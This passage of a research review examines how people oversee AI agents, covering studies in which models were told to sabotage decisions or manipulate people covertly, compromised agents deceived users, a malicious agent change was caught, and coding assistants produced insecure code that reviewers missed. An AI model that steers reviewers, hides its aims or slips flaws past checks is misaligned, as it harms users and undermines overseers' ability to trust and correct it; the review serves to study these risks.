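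That explanation is plausible and fits what developers say about prompts, but a bug report does not always show why someone changed a setting. It is also hard to tell how much automatic approval added to the risk. It appeared in 28% of the reports, but a quarter of Claude Code sessions now start with almost all prompts turned off, so the 28% alone does not show that these users had more than their share of accidents. The two figures cover different products and periods, so comparing them can't show whether automatic approval made accidents more likely.

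In 31 reports, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to make a good decision. One user asked OpenAI's agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it. It also included an option to turn off future prompts for the editing command. Other prompts were short but just as unhelpful, such as a command to run a project's set-up script. These users needed to see what the command would do to their files, whereas fewer prompts might have helped Anthropic's testers pay attention.

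## Agents that argue for a choice, and agents turned against their users

An agent that waits for approval can also explain its plan to the reviewer, answer questions and recommend one option over another. A reviewer who can't check everything has to rely on some of the agent's messages. Researchers have tested whether an AI system can use this reliance to lead people to a bad decision.

### The 2024 sabotage test

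Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes an early test of this kind, called "human decision sabotage". Participants made fictional business decisions with the help of an AI model, because there was more information than they could absorb alone. The researchers told the model to steer them to the wrong decision without arousing suspicion. Some versions of the model pushed harder than others, and a control version did not try to influence anyone. The researchers recorded whether participants decided correctly and asked them how suspicious the model had seemed.

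It is necessary to measure both people's decisions and their suspicion, because a model that misleads people but also alarms them would probably soon lose its influence. People who worked with the most aggressive version made the correct decision less often, but they also found the model more suspicious. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect, but the experiment was small and could have missed a modest one.

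Many participants noticed the sabotage or found it when they checked the model's work. Others seemed to accept its advice without scepticism. Anthropic did not conclude that the model was a skilled manipulator, since apathy or excessive trust could also explain the participants' mistakes. An apathetic reviewer would approve an honest agent's errors just as readily.

Anthropic thought the test needed more realistic decisions and more realistic levels of trust in the model. Later experiments have used everyday choices, much larger samples, and professionals doing the kind of work they normally do. Some of these experiments found substantial effects from models that hid their aims.

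Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options before and after consulting an AI adviser. The decisions were ordinary, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work, and one option was the best under the scenario's conditions. Some people got a neutral adviser, some got one with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and some got one that had the same aim and also used established influence tactics.

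The two advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called these two advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Asking reviewers whether an agent is helpful would therefore be a poor way to detect that it is misleading them.

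The influence tactics did not reliably add to the effect. Some participants mentioned unprompted that the adviser might have an ulterior motive. All the choices were hypothetical, and the advisers had each participant's personality profile, which a coding agent would normally lack.

AI investment advice can similarly help investors or steer them towards the worse fund, according to *KI beeinflusst Auswahl von Aktienfonds*, a German news report on an experiment in Bayreuth with 3,700 people.

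The difference between 2024 and 2026 may be partly due to more persuasive models. But the experiments also differ in size and in the kind of decision people had to make, so comparing them can't show how much the models have changed.

### An honest agent with a random preference

In the experiments above, some options were worse than others, but experts often face choices with more than one reasonable answer, such as which statistical method to use. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand their work to an agent still make these choices themselves. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 analysts with experience in causal inference (working out what caused what from data).

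The analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. Its board had to decide whether to offer the service to every farm or end it, and the service needed to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth extending. The board had not said how to measure productivity.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices this left to the analysts. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels and adjust for other differences. They could assess only the enrolled farms or the whole membership, and they could weight farms equally or by how much they produced. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. The threshold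 was 3% to 4%, so a shift of that size could easily change the recommendation.

A coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each of these four decisions and for the final recommendation. The analysts did not know this. The agent made the best honest case for its option. It was not allowed to falsify data, and it had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, as the German site KIberblick explains in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

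Researchers usually measure overreliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice, but they can't do that when both options are defensible. Counting how often people agree with the agent doesn't work either, because an analyst and an agent may choose the same method for the same good reason.

Random assignment solves this problem. Suppose 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare if left alone, and the agent has no influence. If a coin flip decides which measure the agent favours, 80% of analysts will agree with it when it favours yield per hectare and 20% when it favours the other measure. The average is 50%, whatever the analysts prefer. Average agreement well above 50% must come from the agent's influence or from chance.

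The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the four analytical decisions. In other words, they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. This was one of four effects that the researchers had listed in their analysis plan:

| What the agent's preference might change | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The choice in the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
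| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

Analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option. But the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Much of the 86% may therefore come from analysts who had no view and accepted a reasonable suggestion. There is no way to tell from the trial which analysts found the agent's argument convincing and which just went along with it.

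The direct effect on the final recommendation is much less certain. If the agent's preference made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.069), and researchers conventionally require less than 5%. The trial had less data on recommendations because each analyst made only one, compared with four analytical decisions.

The agent may still have affected the recommendations indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst could therefore reject the agent's final advice and still reach a conclusion that depended on its earlier suggestions. Similarly, when someone reviews an agent's work only at the end, earlier choices may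 already have determined the result.

### Whose arguments the analysts gave

When the researchers asked the analysts afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately and may not have been hiding anything. Someone convinced by an argument will naturally repeat it without saying where it came from. But a manager who reads a well-argued justification can't tell from it whether the analyst considered the alternatives. Turner makes the related point that the analysis itself can look sound even if it depends on choices its author barely thought about.

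*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that none of research experience, education, self-rated skill or trust in AI reliably predicted who would resist the agent's influence. But the trial had only 50 analysts, so it could have detected only large differences between groups. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and almost a third had no more than two years of professional experience in analysis. People who know a field well might have firmer views about what to measure.

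Using the agent also seems to have improved the work. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI, and about 6 of their 11 analyses (55%) had serious flaws in the method or code, compared with about 3 of the 50 (6%) done with the agent. That difference is too large to be explained by chance alone. The analysts without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. But 新智元 reports that they had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort. The comparison still makes it hard to argue that the analysts should have ignored the agent.

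The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so it is a weaker safeguard than a plan registered before any data existed. I don't think this casts much doubt on the main result, because few choices of analysis could produce a 72-point effect where none existed, but I would be more cautious about the exploratory analysis.

Neither option in these decisions was wrong, so the trial included no harmful proposals and has no unsafe approval rate. An analyst who accepted every suggestion might still refuse to delete a client's database. The closest the trial came to a mistake was when the agent's recommendation conflicted with the analyst's own estimate, and the evidence that the agent influenced those decisions was weak.

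The trial undermines one reason for requiring approval, which is that a second person brings an independent view. This matters more if everyone uses the same model. When the agent had no assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. Many teams using this agent could therefore reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation, a risk the researchers also raise.

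### Measuring manipulation

The analysts' agent had to be honest. A model without that requirement might influence people more, or in ways they would object to if they knew. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested this for Google DeepMind, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

They distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal and offers evidence and reasons that the other person can examine. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The analysts' agent falls between the two, because it gave honest reasons but hid that a coin flip had determined which side it argued.

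On this definition, manipulation is wrong even if it fails, because it disregards a person's right to think for themselves. The researchers therefore measured both propensity, which is how often the model used manipulative techniques, and efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed compared with a control group. Efficacy also includes changes that came from ordinary persuasion, so it does not isolate the effect of manipulation.

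The project consisted of nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Participants first rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100. Most then discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges. In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it a hidden goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive people or make up information. The control group read information cards instead.

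The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison shows what a conversation with the model adds to one-sided reading. This is a more demanding test than a comparison with no information, and it rules out the objection that people changed their minds only because they had heard one side of the argument.

After the conversation, participants gave their view again and chose whether to act on it, first by committing in principle and then with money. A decision about money is closer to an approval than a rating on a scale is. Each participant then received an explanation of the experiment and had to pass a quiz on it.

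The model used manipulative techniques when the researchers told it to, and it could change both beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between the three topics and between countries. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a model in the setting where people will use it, and that a result from one region may not hold in another. By the same reasoning, an experiment about investments is weak evidence of how programmers respond to an agent that argues for a risky command.

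How often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how well it changed people's minds. This fits the finding by Sabour and colleagues that influence tactics added little to the effect of a hidden aim. It also fits the analysts' readiness to follow an agent that used no tricks. A company that scans an agent's messages for manipulative language could therefore miss much of the agent's influence on reviewers.

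In these studies, people discussed one topic with the model and gave their view straight afterwards. An agent that asks for approval has a similar opportunity to persuade, because it discusses the action just as the reviewer has to decide, and the reviewer may never have thought about the question before. But the studies did not measure whether people would approve a harmful action.

### Agents turned against their users

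An attacker can also compromise an agent and turn it against its user. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 303 online participants each did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or booking travel. The agent was compromised every time. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

In the experiment, 14.1% of participants perceived the deception. The 8.6% reported in the paper's summary covers only those who had seen just a general notice at the start.

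Both figures also appear to be shares of tasks, not of people. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 85 participants perceived an attack and 218 did not, so 28% of people noticed something at least once. The 14.1% rate is compatible with this only if it counts each task separately. The result is still poor, but it is more accurate to say that most people missed most of the deceptions than that only one person in twelve noticed anything.

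Only 2.7% of those given the general notice could correctly describe the problem. The 8.6% also includes "unsure" answers, some of which may reflect only a vague suspicion. The researchers asked people what they noticed, not what they accepted, so none of these figures is a catch rate.

People were poor judges of their own vigilance. Before the tasks, about three-quarters said they often checked an AI system's output, and about as many felt confident that they could spot problems. Confident people noticed about the same share of the deceptions (8.0%) as less confident people (8.9%). Participants rated the medical task as having the most serious consequences, yet they noticed only 7.3% of the deceptions in it. Several participants told the researchers that they were concentrating on finishing the task, which may explain why people missed so many deceptions.

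The evidence on trust is less consistent. People who trusted the agent less during a task noticed 23% of deceptions, compared with 7% for those who trusted it more. But noticing something odd will make someone trust the agent less, so this doesn't show that distrust made people more observant. Trust measured before the experiment would be better evidence, but the paper's two analyses of it disagree. One found that it made no difference, and the other found that the people who noticed a deception had started out less trusting.

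### Whether experts notice more

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals noticed fewer deceptions than other people. Among participants who saw only the notice, the rates were 6.8% for professionals and 9.6% for the others. They suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output and assume the agent is working as it should.

The numbers don't establish this. Even if we treat every task as a separate observation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in the professionals' favour to 7 points against them. The professionals also did slightly worse in the other two groups, but all three differences together could still be due to chance. In a separate comparison, people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of deceptions, while people with less education noticed 10.7%. This difference is larger, but education is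 not the same as expertise in a task.

Most of the tasks were also outside the professionals' field. The paper defines professionals by their knowledge of computing, which gives no special advantage in reading a medical report, and only two of the nine tasks involved code. The professionals did no better in one of those two, where none of them noticed the problem, compared with 8.1% of the others, though the groups for a single task were small.

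Other evidence suggests that expertise can help when the fault is in the work itself. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more of the test finished more of it but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less.

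These findings are compatible, because an expert can recognise a bad statistical model but has no particular reason to suspect that a competent-looking answer comes from an agent someone else controls. It is too early to say how much expertise protects reviewers from either problem, since one study had 20 participants and the differences in the other were uncertain.

### Which warnings helped

Li and colleagues compared three warnings. Some participants saw only the general notice at the start. Others also had a small reminder beside every response from the agent. The third group got an alert when the agent produced something suspicious, and had to acknowledge it before continuing.

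| Warning | Deceptions that participants noticed |
|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder with every response | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupts | 25.0% |

Only 24% of the people who got the notice remembered seeing it, so its weak result is unsurprising. The reminder and the alert both did better, and the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance. That matters because interrupting people takes more of their time. The paper reports conflicting group sizes, which leaves some doubt about whether the groups were comparable.

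The alert helped most when people could easily check the output. The share who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% with the notice to 40% with the alert for a cover letter, and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search. For travel bookings and email, where checking took more work, the share reached only 15% with the alert. The alert group had about 20 people per task, so 40% is 8 people and 15% is 3, and the exact figures are very imprecise. The pattern is still plausible, because people who see a warning have to check the output themselves.

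The experiment probably overstates how well the alert works. The agent was compromised in every task, so the alert was never a false alarm. In everyday use, most agents are not compromised, and a system that can't reliably detect deception would interrupt people over harmless output. They might then learn to dismiss the alert, as they do with approval prompts.

The alert may also have influenced the answers directly. Someone who has just dismissed a message about suspicious output has a reason to say that something seemed unusual, whether or not they looked into it. Even so, people reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks.

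Warnings could also make people more trusting. Participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the deception often reported trusting AI agents more afterwards. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them, and one technology professional said the alert had made them feel safer.

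## Insecure code from coding assistants

Code is good material for testing reviewers because researchers can check whether the reviewers were right. Researchers can define a flaw using the public catalogue of common software weaknesses that security specialists keep, plant it at a known place in a program, and later see whether it is still there by reading the code or attacking the program.

Researchers have studied how often coding assistants write insecure code, how often people accept it, and whether the finished program is less secure than one people would have written without help. An assistant can reduce the number of insecure programs even if people accept most of the insecure ones it writes. Suppose it writes 100 programs, 40 of them insecure, and programmers repair 10 of those and accept the other 30. If the programmers would have written 35 insecure programs on their own, the assistant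 has made the software slightly safer. Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, warns that it is easy to assume that a model that writes insecure code also makes developers ship more of it.

### How often assistants write insecure code

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested an early version of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each with a gap that a careless programmer might fill with a particular security weakness, and asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to complete each one. After discarding suggestions that would not run, they had 1,689 programs. They checked most of these with CodeQL, a scanner that searches code for known insecure patterns, and the rest by hand. About 40% of all the programs contained the weakness.

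The results varied greatly from one task to the next. Copilot wrote insecure code in all 21 of its attempts at one task and in none of its 18 attempts at another. The surrounding code also affected the results. When Copilot had to check whether a website's user was a moderator, 11 of its 22 programs had a password or similar secret written into the code. Pearce and colleagues then added a few lines that loaded other passwords safely, and the number fell to 1 of 22. Copilot predicted the most likely continuation of the existing code, so it tended to write good code when the code before it was good.

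The researchers chose tasks where a weakness was likely, so the 40% is not an estimate for everyday programming. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites a test of Copilot on general programming exercises, where a different scanner found certain weaknesses in about 2% of the code. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%.

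Current models nearly always write code that works, but how often it is secure varies widely between tests. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave six models 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, wrote working programs for 410 of them, but 297 of those were insecure. GPT-5.6-Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, wrote 401 working programs, of which 290 were insecure. On the 271 tasks that all six models could solve, these two each wrote secure code 27.7% of the time.

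*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports almost the opposite. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 did 48 tasks five times each, and 86.7% of its programs were both working and secure, although the prompt asked only for working code. The two tests used different models, but that is unlikely to explain a gap between 25% and 87%, and the difference in tasks probably matters more. The failures in the second test were very consistent. Claude Code produced no secure solution to six of the 48 tasks in any of the five sessions, so asking again would not have produced one.

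Asking for secure code has mixed results. In the same test, a general request for security raised the share of secure programs from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share that worked from 94.2% to 88.8%, so the share that were both secure and working hardly changed. More specific advice may work better. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote correct and secure code for 61% of tasks without a reminder and 82% with a reminder tailored to the weaknesses in each task. The comparison covered only 28 tasks, so the size of that improvement is very uncertain.

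Some of the apparent loss of function comes from the tests themselves. In one part of the same study, detailed security requirements caused the model to fail six tasks that it had passed without them. In four of the six, its code was stricter than the task required, which a programmer might well prefer. For example, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the automatic test used "pass1" to register.

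The measured rate of insecure code also depends on how flaws are found. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a test in which CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of Copilot's programs, while people who read the same programs found it in 74%. Scanners miss flaws that match none of their rules, so a count based only on a scanner can be far too low. A test that measures only security has a different problem, because a program that does nothing has no weaknesses and would pass, just as a reviewer can get a perfect score by refusing everything.

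### Programs written with and without an assistant

The best-known user studies of this question seem to disagree. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, recruited mostly university students, along with some professional programmers. They randomly gave about two-thirds of them an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model that shares its name with the company's present agent. The analysis covers 33 people with the assistant and 14 without. Everyone had up to two hours and could search the web. Two researchers then judged whether each solution was secure:

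| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on every task except the one in C. But the group without it had only 14 people, so each counts for 7 percentage points. On the signing task, for example, 1 of 33 people with the assistant succeeded, compared with 3 of 14 without it.

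Perry and colleagues combined the five tasks, adjusted for programming experience, student status and security training, and found that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure solution. This result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), although they write in their summary that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 70% to no effect. If one person's five answers tend to resemble each other, the interval should probably be wider.

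One of the results for single tasks is also doubtful. According to the paper's text, 36% of people with the assistant and 7% of those without it wrote code open to SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database through an ordinary text field. The paper's table gives 21% for those without the assistant, which agrees with its other totals. The difference between the groups is statistically significant if one person without the assistant made the mistake (7%), but not if three did (21%).

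The finding about trust is more consistent. On all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it did. People who trusted the assistant more also tended to write less secure code. On the folder task, the average trust rating was 4.0 among people whose solutions were insecure and 1.5 among those whose solutions were secure, though only four people with the assistant wrote a secure one. This doesn't show that trust caused the mistakes, because people who know more about security may both write safer code and trust the assistant less. In 87% of secure solutions, people had substantially changed the assistant's code.

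Sandoval and colleagues asked students to write a shopping list program in C, with 11 functions to complete over two weeks. Half had an assistant that suggested short pieces of code as they typed. Of 105 students who signed up, 58 submitted code. Three researchers read all the code together and recorded every security bug, which took 66 hours of combined work.

They then tested whether the assistant made things worse by more than a tolerable amount, as medical researchers do with side effects. They chose a margin of 10%:

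average bug rate with the assistant < 1.10 × average bug rate without it

The result for severe bugs per line of code was statistically significant when the researchers counted all functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly missed significance when they counted only those that passed basic tests (p = 0.06). The researchers acknowledge that the choice of 10% was a judgment.

The result also depends on whether bugs are counted per line, per function or in total. Students with the assistant had fewer severe bugs per line but slightly more per function that passed the tests (2.24, compared with 2.14 for the other students). They also finished more functions, so their working code contained 278 severe bugs in total, while the other group's contained 180. The rates are the fairer comparison for someone who wants a particular program written, but the totals matter more if assistants lead people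 to write much more software.

Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from their tasks. The only task on which Perry's participants did no worse with the assistant was in C, like Sandoval's, and there the assistant often answered in the wrong language and nobody copied its code directly. Sandoval notes that programmers make so many mistakes in C, with or without help, that the mistakes could hide a difference between groups. He also thinks the result could be different for web software, which has different common flaws.

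The assistants also worked differently. Perry's participants could request a complete solution and paste it in, whereas the students got short suggestions. The students wrote 60% of the final code and introduced 63% of the bugs, so the assistant's code was about as buggy as their own. The results may conflict less than the papers' conclusions do, since Perry's sample was small enough that the true effect could be close to zero, and the C study's results are consistent with a small one.

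Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on web software in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They paid 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build a small website where users could register, log in and manage a list of links. A third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third used the paid version, and a third had no AI. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security and gave each working submission one point for each of five weaknesses it avoided.

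The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.077), but there is no sign that the assistant made the websites less secure. Of the developers with Gemini, 19% stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of those without it. But in all three groups, more than 90% of developers left their site open to forged requests, in which another website tricks a logged-in user's browser into taking an action. Gemini may have helped most where secure code is the standard answer to the request, as with storing passwords, and least where the developer has to think of a protection that nobody asked for.

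These studies show that people often fail to remove security flaws. Developers in all of Jost's groups avoided fewer than half of the weaknesses, on average. Taken together, the studies don't support a general claim that assistants make programs less secure.

### What developers do with insecure suggestions

None of these studies controlled how often the assistant was wrong. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh and colleagues gave 20 of 30 professional developers AI tools built to suggest insecure code, so the study is much closer to a test with planted proposals. Ten developers had a tool that wrote whole pieces of code on request, ten had one that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. All were asked to encrypt some text, query a database and run a system command. The table shows how many wrote insecure code, with the encryption task split into the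 choice of key and the choice of method. One developer without an AI tool did not finish the encryption task.

| Part of the work | Code on request | Line completion | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Encryption method | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| Database query | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System command | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Developers who could request code used the tool's insecure suggestion in 33 of 40 cases (about 83%). They typically typed a short request, skimmed the result and checked that it ran. Four were not confident that they understood the code they submitted.

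The developers with line completion did better, mainly because most of them began by searching the web for examples and already knew what they wanted to write. They were more vulnerable when something went wrong. One had chosen a secure encryption method but accepted the tool's insecure one while trying to fix an unrelated error. This difference between the tools supports the idea that Perry's participants were at more risk than Sandoval's because they could request complete solutions.

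The suggestions may have made no difference to whether the database query was secure. Nine of the ten developers who used the request tool accepted its insecure query, but nine of the ten without any tool wrote an insecure query themselves. Developers also sometimes wrote safe code without taking care to. Eight of those without a tool wrote a safe system command because the function they used is safe by default, and the one who wrote a safe query said it was an accident.

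Knowing about security did not help much. Of the developers with a tool, none of the 8 who worked mainly in cybersecurity used a secure encryption key, while 2 of the other 12 did. When the researchers asked afterwards, most of the specialists already knew about the problems but said they had concentrated on making the program work in the time they had. These groups are far too small to show that specialists are worse, but the specialists' answers suggest that people can recognise a weakness when asked about it and still not look for it while they work.

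A few developers did resist. One avoided the tool on the last task because she had noticed that she stopped considering other solutions once she saw its code. Another refused the tool's code in two tasks because he doubted that it would work, which also protected him from security flaws he wasn't thinking about. He said he would gladly have used the code if he had known the tool was reliable.

Sandoval and colleagues also traced how one common bug, in which a program may use memory after releasing it, got into the shopping list code of the 24 students whose final versions contained it. By the paper's counts, the assistant suggested the bug to these students 230 times and they accepted it 53 times, or 23%. That is much lower than the 83% among Oh's developers, but it measures something different, because it counts every suggestion and the assistant could repeat one many times as a student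 typed. One student saw the bug 69 times, accepted it 5 times and ended up with it in 4 places. A reviewer who refuses most bad suggestions can therefore still let the flaw in if the tool keeps offering it. The counts exclude students who avoided the bug entirely.

In *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), 81.1% of surveyed developers said they had seen insecure suggestions from coding assistants that predict a programmer's next edit, and 13.4% said they saw more than ten a day. The developers could report only the suggestions they recognised as insecure. The survey found that security knowledge helped people recognise flaws only if they also had enough practical experience, and that experience alone rarely helped with security.

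### Defects that pass the tests

Most of Oh's developers checked only whether the code worked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues measured how much this kind of checking misses when the fault is in the code's behavior. Each of the 36 programmers completed six tasks, and the agent left a silent defect in two of them. In one example, the program should have subtracted refunds when totaling each member's charges, but it ignored them.

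All of these were functional defects, not security flaws, so the results are only indirect evidence about insecure code. People might catch fewer security flaws, because each silent defect broke a requirement in the task description, whereas descriptions of software often contain nothing about attackers.

The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. That is well above the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, but the programmers had written requirements to check against and faulty code in four of their six tasks. In the 43 cases where a defect remained, the review failed at different points:

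| What the programmer did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Saw output that exposed the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Most of these programmers did more than simply approve the code, but their extra steps could not have revealed the fault. To find the missing refund, for example, a programmer could enter a charge and an equal refund and check whether the total was zero. Running the supplied example again would not reveal the error. Some programmers asked the agent to review its own code, but this gave them no independent view of what might be wrong.

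Programmers were, on average, only slightly less confident when they missed a defect than when they fixed it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough, on average, on the one they fixed. But comparing ratings between people did not show who had checked more.

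Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking for the defect. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished successful reviews from failed ones.

Skill mattered more here than in Oh's study. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

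The study also suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a single success may be enough to restore people's trust in the agent.

This is an interesting possibility, but the evidence for it is thin. The 9% comes from six people. Programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects they met before a visible failure, so if the extra care had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39% instead of falling to 9%. The paper's totals also differ by one. It reports that programmers fixed 40% of the 35 defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the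 smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

There is better evidence that the programmers improved after getting feedback. Halfway through, the researchers showed them the results of their first three tasks. The share of silent defects the programmers fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks more often concerned the actual requirements, and they more often understood the output. Their confidence hardly changed.

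Suspicion may explain part of this improvement. One participant said the results had made him think there might be a trap. In real work, programmers seldom have such a clear reason to expect a planted fault, so the 28% from the first half may better reflect how people review an agent's work when nothing seems wrong.

### Reviewing what agents submit

Interviews suggest that developers rely on passing tests in their own work too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at least weekly. The developers supervised an agent by setting limits before it started, planning the work with it, watching it as it ran, and reviewing the result. The developers found the agent's code hard to review, and some treated test results as a guarantee that it was correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for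 efficient rather than perfect oversight.

That is often a sensible choice, since nobody can read everything an agent writes. But the silent defects show that problems can go unnoticed when the tests don't cover a requirement. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical.

When the developer who ran the agent has finished, they may submit the code as a pull request for other people to review. Comparisons of pull requests do not show that agents generally write less secure code than people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five agents with those from people. Passwords or other credentials written into the code appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. A dangerous way of running text as code appeared in 0.2% of the agents' and 0.8% of people's. These figures don't show that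 agents are more careful, because developers may give agents different work from their own and may remove some flaws before submitting the code.

They are also far lower than the rates in benchmarks, because most code changes give little opportunity for any particular flaw. Pull request reviewers will therefore see each kind of flaw very rarely, and people tend to miss rare targets.

Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found 675 security-related submissions among more than 33,000 pull requests by agents. In these submissions, agents repeatedly introduced certain kinds of flaw, including injection flaws and path traversal, which lets someone reach files outside the permitted folder. The quality of the agent's description had little effect on whether people accepted the change.

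The amount of human review varies widely between coding agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent received an average of 3.6 human reviews, while those from the agents Codex and Devin typically got one or two quick ones. Review records cover 51% of Copilot's pull requests and 5% of Codex's. It is unclear how many of the others had no review and how many had one that left no record.

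A reviewer at this stage can stop serious harm. In a 2026 incident report, the UK AI Security Institute described how a human reviewer stopped an agent's malicious change to an open-source project.

There is less evidence that reviewers notice security in ordinary changes. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that people had accepted or rejected without discussion. Of these, 98.5% left the number of known vulnerabilities unchanged, and the study found no effect of adding or removing vulnerabilities on the chance of acceptance. Because so few changes altered the number, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A change that fixed one vulnerability and introduced another would also have left the number unchanged.

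## Ways to help reviewers: clearer records, forced pauses and rules set in advance

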